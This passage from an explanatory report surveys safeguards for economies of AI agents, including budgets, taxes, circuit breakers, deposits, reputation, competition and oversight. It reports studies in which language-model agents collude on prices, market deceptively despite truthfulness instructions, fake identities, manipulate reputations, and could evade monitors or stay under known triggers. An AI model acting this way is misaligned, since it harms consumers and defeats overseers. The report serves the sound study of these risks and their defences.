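Freelancer.com recorded every use of its tool, which avoids that problem. But OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the launch, so workers without the tool could also get help with their letters. Cui and colleagues allowed for a one-time effect of GPT-4 that differed between the two groups, but a gradual effect could still distort their results. Many workers with access tried the tool, but Cui and colleagues found that sales of the plans that included it stayed stable after the launch. Sales might have risen if other workers' success had attracted buyers.

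These studies concern trading programs, pricing software and writing tools, none of which bargains with other agents on a consumer's behalf. To study how advantages spread among consumer agents, researchers would need to know which agent each person used, what it earned and why people switched. Anthropic's market provided data on the first two, but nobody could switch. A company that runs such agents could give a stronger model to a random group of users, let others see the results and record who asks to switch.

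## Proposed safeguards for agent ecosystems

A small advantage leaves a whole population worse off only when one strategy gains an edge, other agents copy it, and its spread does more harm than good. A safeguard can act on any of these steps. Many of the proposals come from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.), which combines market rules with safety standards for each agent, monitoring and outside regulation. The paper acknowledges that many of these measures are not yet fully developed, so most of the evidence comes from other work.

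### Equal budgets

One way to reduce the initial edge is to equalise what agents can spend. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of a special currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

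The test compares what agents buy, which may differ from what they achieve with it. Suppose two agents each spend their whole budget on ten hours of computing. One earns $3 an hour from it and the other $2. Neither user envies the other's purchase, but one ends up with $30 and the other with $20. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and add that better agents may also bid more skilfully.

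Giving everyone a fresh, equal budget at regular intervals would keep a better agent from using its past winnings to outbid the others, as long as nobody can turn profits into more currency. Equal budgets wouldn't stop that agent from spreading, because users could still switch to it. The system also needs a reliable way to identify people, because someone with ten fake identities would get ten budgets.

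### Taxes, rate limits and circuit breakers

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trading. If the tax were a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sent 1,000 offers to gain 50 cents would lose money. But a buyer's agent that contacted 200 sellers to save 15 cents would pay 20 cents, so the tax would also prevent some useful searches.

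A tax on messages narrows an agent's lead only if the agent sends more messages than its rivals. If the agent leads because it bargains better, everyone pays the same tax and the lead stays the same. A strategy with a smaller lead may still spread, but more slowly, as in the donation game. The extra time helps only if someone uses it, for example to develop a counter-strategy or change the rules.

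Rate limits, which cap how often an agent can act, have the same weakness. They are more useful where speed itself causes the harm, as batch auctions are in stock trading.

A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when it detects danger, such as a sudden jump in the number of transactions. Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels, from higher fees for a few very active agents to a pause of all non-essential activity. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a simpler version in a simulated stock market, where hundreds of agents traded the way three language models had in earlier tests. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. The pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 runs with a fake headline. Automatic halts that didn't wait for a language model's answer, combined with strict loss limits outside the model,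 prevented the crashes.

These results support using circuit breakers against sudden crashes, provided the breakers react fast enough. A strategy that spreads a little each day might never trigger one. Agents may also learn to stay just below a known limit, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the exact triggers secret.

### Charging for harm

If a strategy's user must pay for the harm it does to the other player, the strategy spreads only when the user's gain is larger than that harm. Its spread then makes the population better off, assuming the money goes back to the participants. In the market example at the start, any charge above $4.13 would have stopped the stronger agent from spreading. If the market's operator had underestimated the harm of $5.13 and charged $4, everyone would still have switched.

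Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that adds a lot of repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so it would pay a fee based on how closely its text resembles existing entries. They note that repetition is sometimes useful, and that setting the fee would require a good estimate of what new information is worth. Agents might also avoid the fee by rewording old text.

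*Institutional AI* provides the best experimental evidence for changing agents' incentives. Pairs of language-model agents sold several products and could raise their profits by dividing the market between them. In one condition, the agents received only written rules against collusion. In another, a program checked public market results for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list.

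*Institutional AI* reports severe collusion in 45 of the 90 runs without rules and in five of the 90 runs with penalties. The written ban alone made no reliable difference. The enforcement program and the researchers' measure of collusion both relied on visible market results, so the experiment doesn't show how well penalties work against agents that learn to hide their collusion. The published list also conflicts with the advice to keep triggers secret. Agents can respond to a penalty only if they know about it, but the more they know about how a program detects misconduct, the more easily they can evade it.

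### Paying for safety

Careful agents may lose business if safety checks make them slower or more expensive. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) compare this to a fishing fleet that receives a warning about whales. Ninety boats turn back, and only the ten that continue return with fish, so fewer boats may turn back the next day.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes safety certificates, which would let careful agents charge more. This could work when customers want safety but can't recognise it. If a check costs $1 per task and saves the customer an average of $3, a customer who trusts the certificate should be willing to pay the extra dollar. But if the $3 loss falls on strangers, the customer has no financial reason to pay, and careful agents still lose business. In that case the market needs a charge for harm or a rule that requires the check.

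### Reputation and deposits

Reputation can reward good behaviour if agents refuse to deal with those that have cheated. But as *Tempting the Agent* (2026) explains, an agent can escape a bad reputation if it can easily replace its identity. It can also use fake customers to give itself good reviews. *Anduin* (2026) examined 157 days of payments on x402, which it describes as the largest marketplace for AI agents, and estimates that manipulating a typical seller's reputation costs $0.0027. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a related fraud in which a single language-model agent poses as several sellers and words each listing differently.

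Tomašev and colleagues propose tying every agent to a permanent digital identity and a verified legal owner. *Anduin* rates sellers without identity checks, using a chain of payments that starts with the buyer's own past purchases. A cheat would have to spend real money with businesses the buyer already trusts. Both methods could make it harder for newcomers to enter. A rating based on past payments also favours agents that already have many customers, so the protection against fraud might help an early lead to grow.

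A deposit works even if an agent has no reputation to lose. The agent pays money into an account before taking on a risky task and forfeits the money if it misbehaves. Fake identities help less because each one needs its own deposit.

The deposit has to be large if misconduct is hard to detect. Suppose cheating gains an agent $20 and an overseer catches one cheat in four. The deposit must then exceed $80, since a 25% chance of losing $80 cancels the gain. If locking up the $80 costs an honest agent 1% of it per deal, or 80 cents, and the overseer wrongly punishes 1% of honest deals, which costs another 80 cents on average, the agent loses an average of $1.60 per deal. Honest agents that earn less than this per deal would leave the market.

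Nobody has settled how large such deposits should be. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) leaves the calculation to future work but requires that taking part remain worthwhile. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would let agents spend more if they do well on robustness tests, and suggests deposits of computing time. It also leaves the enforcement details to later work.

### Competition as protection

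Competition might protect users even if no company's AI fully shares their aims. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove this for a model in which each company decides how its AI will advise people, and the user then chooses the AI that gives the best results on average. Their condition is that some weighted average of the companies' payoffs comes close to the user's own payoff:

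|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε

Here Uᵢ is company i's payoff, u is the user's payoff, the weights wᵢ can't be negative, and c is a constant. If this holds for every outcome, then in any equilibrium the user gets a payoff within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would provide.

Collina and colleagues use the example of drug companies whose AIs advise doctors. For illustration, suppose half of patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 10 to the patient and the wrong one 6. Each company values the patient's benefit, plus 3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and minus 3 if the doctor prescribes its rival's. These biases cancel, so the average of the two companies' payoffs equals the patient's benefit, and ε is zero.

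If company A had no competitor, its AI would always recommend drug A, and patients would get 8 on average. With a competitor, this can't last. While doctors follow A's advice, company B gets only 5 on average (8 − 3). If B offers unbiased advice, doctors switch to it and B gets 10. Company A can't win them back, because no other advice is better for patients.

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by giving a language model 100 differently worded instructions and comparing its ratings with a target. The best weighted average of these versions had about 52% less error than the best single version on ethical questions, and 71% to 75% less on films. But the versions differed mainly in how they judged ethics or films, while competing companies may share a commercial interest. If every company earned more when people bought more, no weighted average of their aims would remove the bias toward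 selling more.

### How snowballing could weaken competition

A large market share alone wouldn't break this guarantee. In the drug example, company A could advise every doctor without harming patients, as long as company B could still win those doctors with better advice. In simulations by Collina and colleagues with up to six companies, going from one company to two often helped users considerably.

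The protection disappears if B goes bankrupt or A buys it. A's AI can then recommend drug A to everyone again, and patients' average benefit falls from 10 to 8. The same could happen even with dozens of companies if they copied the leader until their AIs all had the same bias. None would then have a reason to offer the missing advice.

A lead in ability can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose B's AI can identify the right drug only 75% of the time, so its best advice gives patients 9 on average. If A's AI can always identify the right drug, it can recommend drug A to half of the patients who need B and still match its rival. Patients then get 9 on average instead of the 10 they would get from unbiased advice, while company A gets 10.5 instead of 10. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) therefore guarantees users only what an aligned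 AI could achieve with the information that all the companies share.

This later work also considers many users with different aims. If companies can tailor their AIs to each person, a similar condition protects every user, even when newcomers with other aims arrive. If each company must offer everyone the same AI, it may withhold useful information from all users to stop some from doing things it dislikes. A single newcomer can then break a guarantee that held before. Models that anyone can download fall into this second category, so they don't get the stronger guarantee, though they may keep more competitors in the market.

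For competition to help users, they also have to know which AI serves them best, because competition rewards whatever wins customers. The fairness ratings in Anthropic's market suggest that users may not know. When El and Zou trained models to win customers, sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing rose 14%, even when the models were told to be truthful.

The guarantee also covers only the user. An agent that serves its user perfectly may still overcharge strangers or skip checks that protect them. In the donation game, competition to serve each user would favour agents that never help others.

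### Whether variety is a safeguard

Tomašev and colleagues want to prevent any group of agents from gaining too much power, for example by taxing very large holdings of computing resources. Such limits may preserve rivals, but the rivals could still be alike, because a hundred independent owners could all use the same model. The limits could also stop a better strategy from spreading.

Price collusion is a good test of whether variety itself helps, because sellers may coordinate more easily if they think alike. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents set prices without communicating, and told the "patient" agents to consider long-term profit.

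| Two sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data than the other | 7% |
| A patient language model and a simpler learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Most kinds of variety lowered prices compared with two patient agents. Replacing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered prices, but there is little sign that the difference between them had an effect of its own, since the mixed pair's 10% is close to 11%, the midpoint between the two uniform pairs. The larger and smaller models colluded almost as well as identical ones, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices too. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and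 3% with five.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, combined inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers. When all four sellers used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly could make, compared with 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers captured none because they set prices even higher than a monopoly would. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

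In Lee's mixed markets, the DeepSeek sellers earned the most and the GPT sellers the least. Lee didn't let sellers switch models, but if sellers copied the most profitable one, they might all end up using DeepSeek. Customers would then face much less collusion than in an all-Claude or all-Gemini market. A safeguard that protects variety could prevent this shift, so its value depends on which strategies it preserves.

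Variety among agents has a clearer benefit when similarity itself causes the harm, as when hundreds of agents sell the same stock at once. It also helps when it keeps a useful counter-strategy available. But variety can't change a game in which the same harmful choice is best against every opponent, so an agent trained against a thousand different strategies in the donation game would still learn not to help.

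The same limit applies to testing agents against many others, which *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends for finding weaknesses in whole groups. In the population-size test, variety led to stronger players, but in a general-sum game a stronger player may just be better at gaining at others' expense, so testers would also have to measure what happens to everyone else.

### Who should enforce the rules

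Most of these safeguards need a central system to verify identities, hold deposits or stop trading. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of it. The paper therefore recommends several independent overseers who can investigate and intervene. Licensed auditors and insurers could also compete to check whether agents meet public safety goals.

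If developers choose their own auditors, lenient auditors may attract the most business and become more common. Insurers have more reason to be strict because they pay for some of the damage an agent causes, but only if the law makes the agent's owner liable for it.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) also wants different institutions to have different powers. Otherwise, Baronchelli expects a few platforms will each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli proposes testing whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

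Several safeguards are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If four safeguards each miss 10% of misconduct independently, one case in 10,000 gets past all of them, but if the same fake identity defeats all four, one case in ten does.

By late 2026, technical standards covered some of the basics. Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents connect to tools and to each other, and ERC-8004 provides a way to register agents and record their reputations. ERC-8004 itself lists fake identities as a security risk, according to *AgentValve* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, called for open standards for proving that a person has authorised an agent's purchase.

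Legal rules for markets of agents are less developed. Wang and Saxena report that in June 2026, Democrats on a US House committee sent the financial regulator 13 questions about AI trading agents that act alike. Competition law applies to pricing agents, but Lee notes that it generally requires an agreement between firms, and agents that collude without communicating may never make one. It is also unclear whom to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini sellers pushed prices up, but DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more from the increase, so penalizing only the sellers that raised prices would miss those that gained most.
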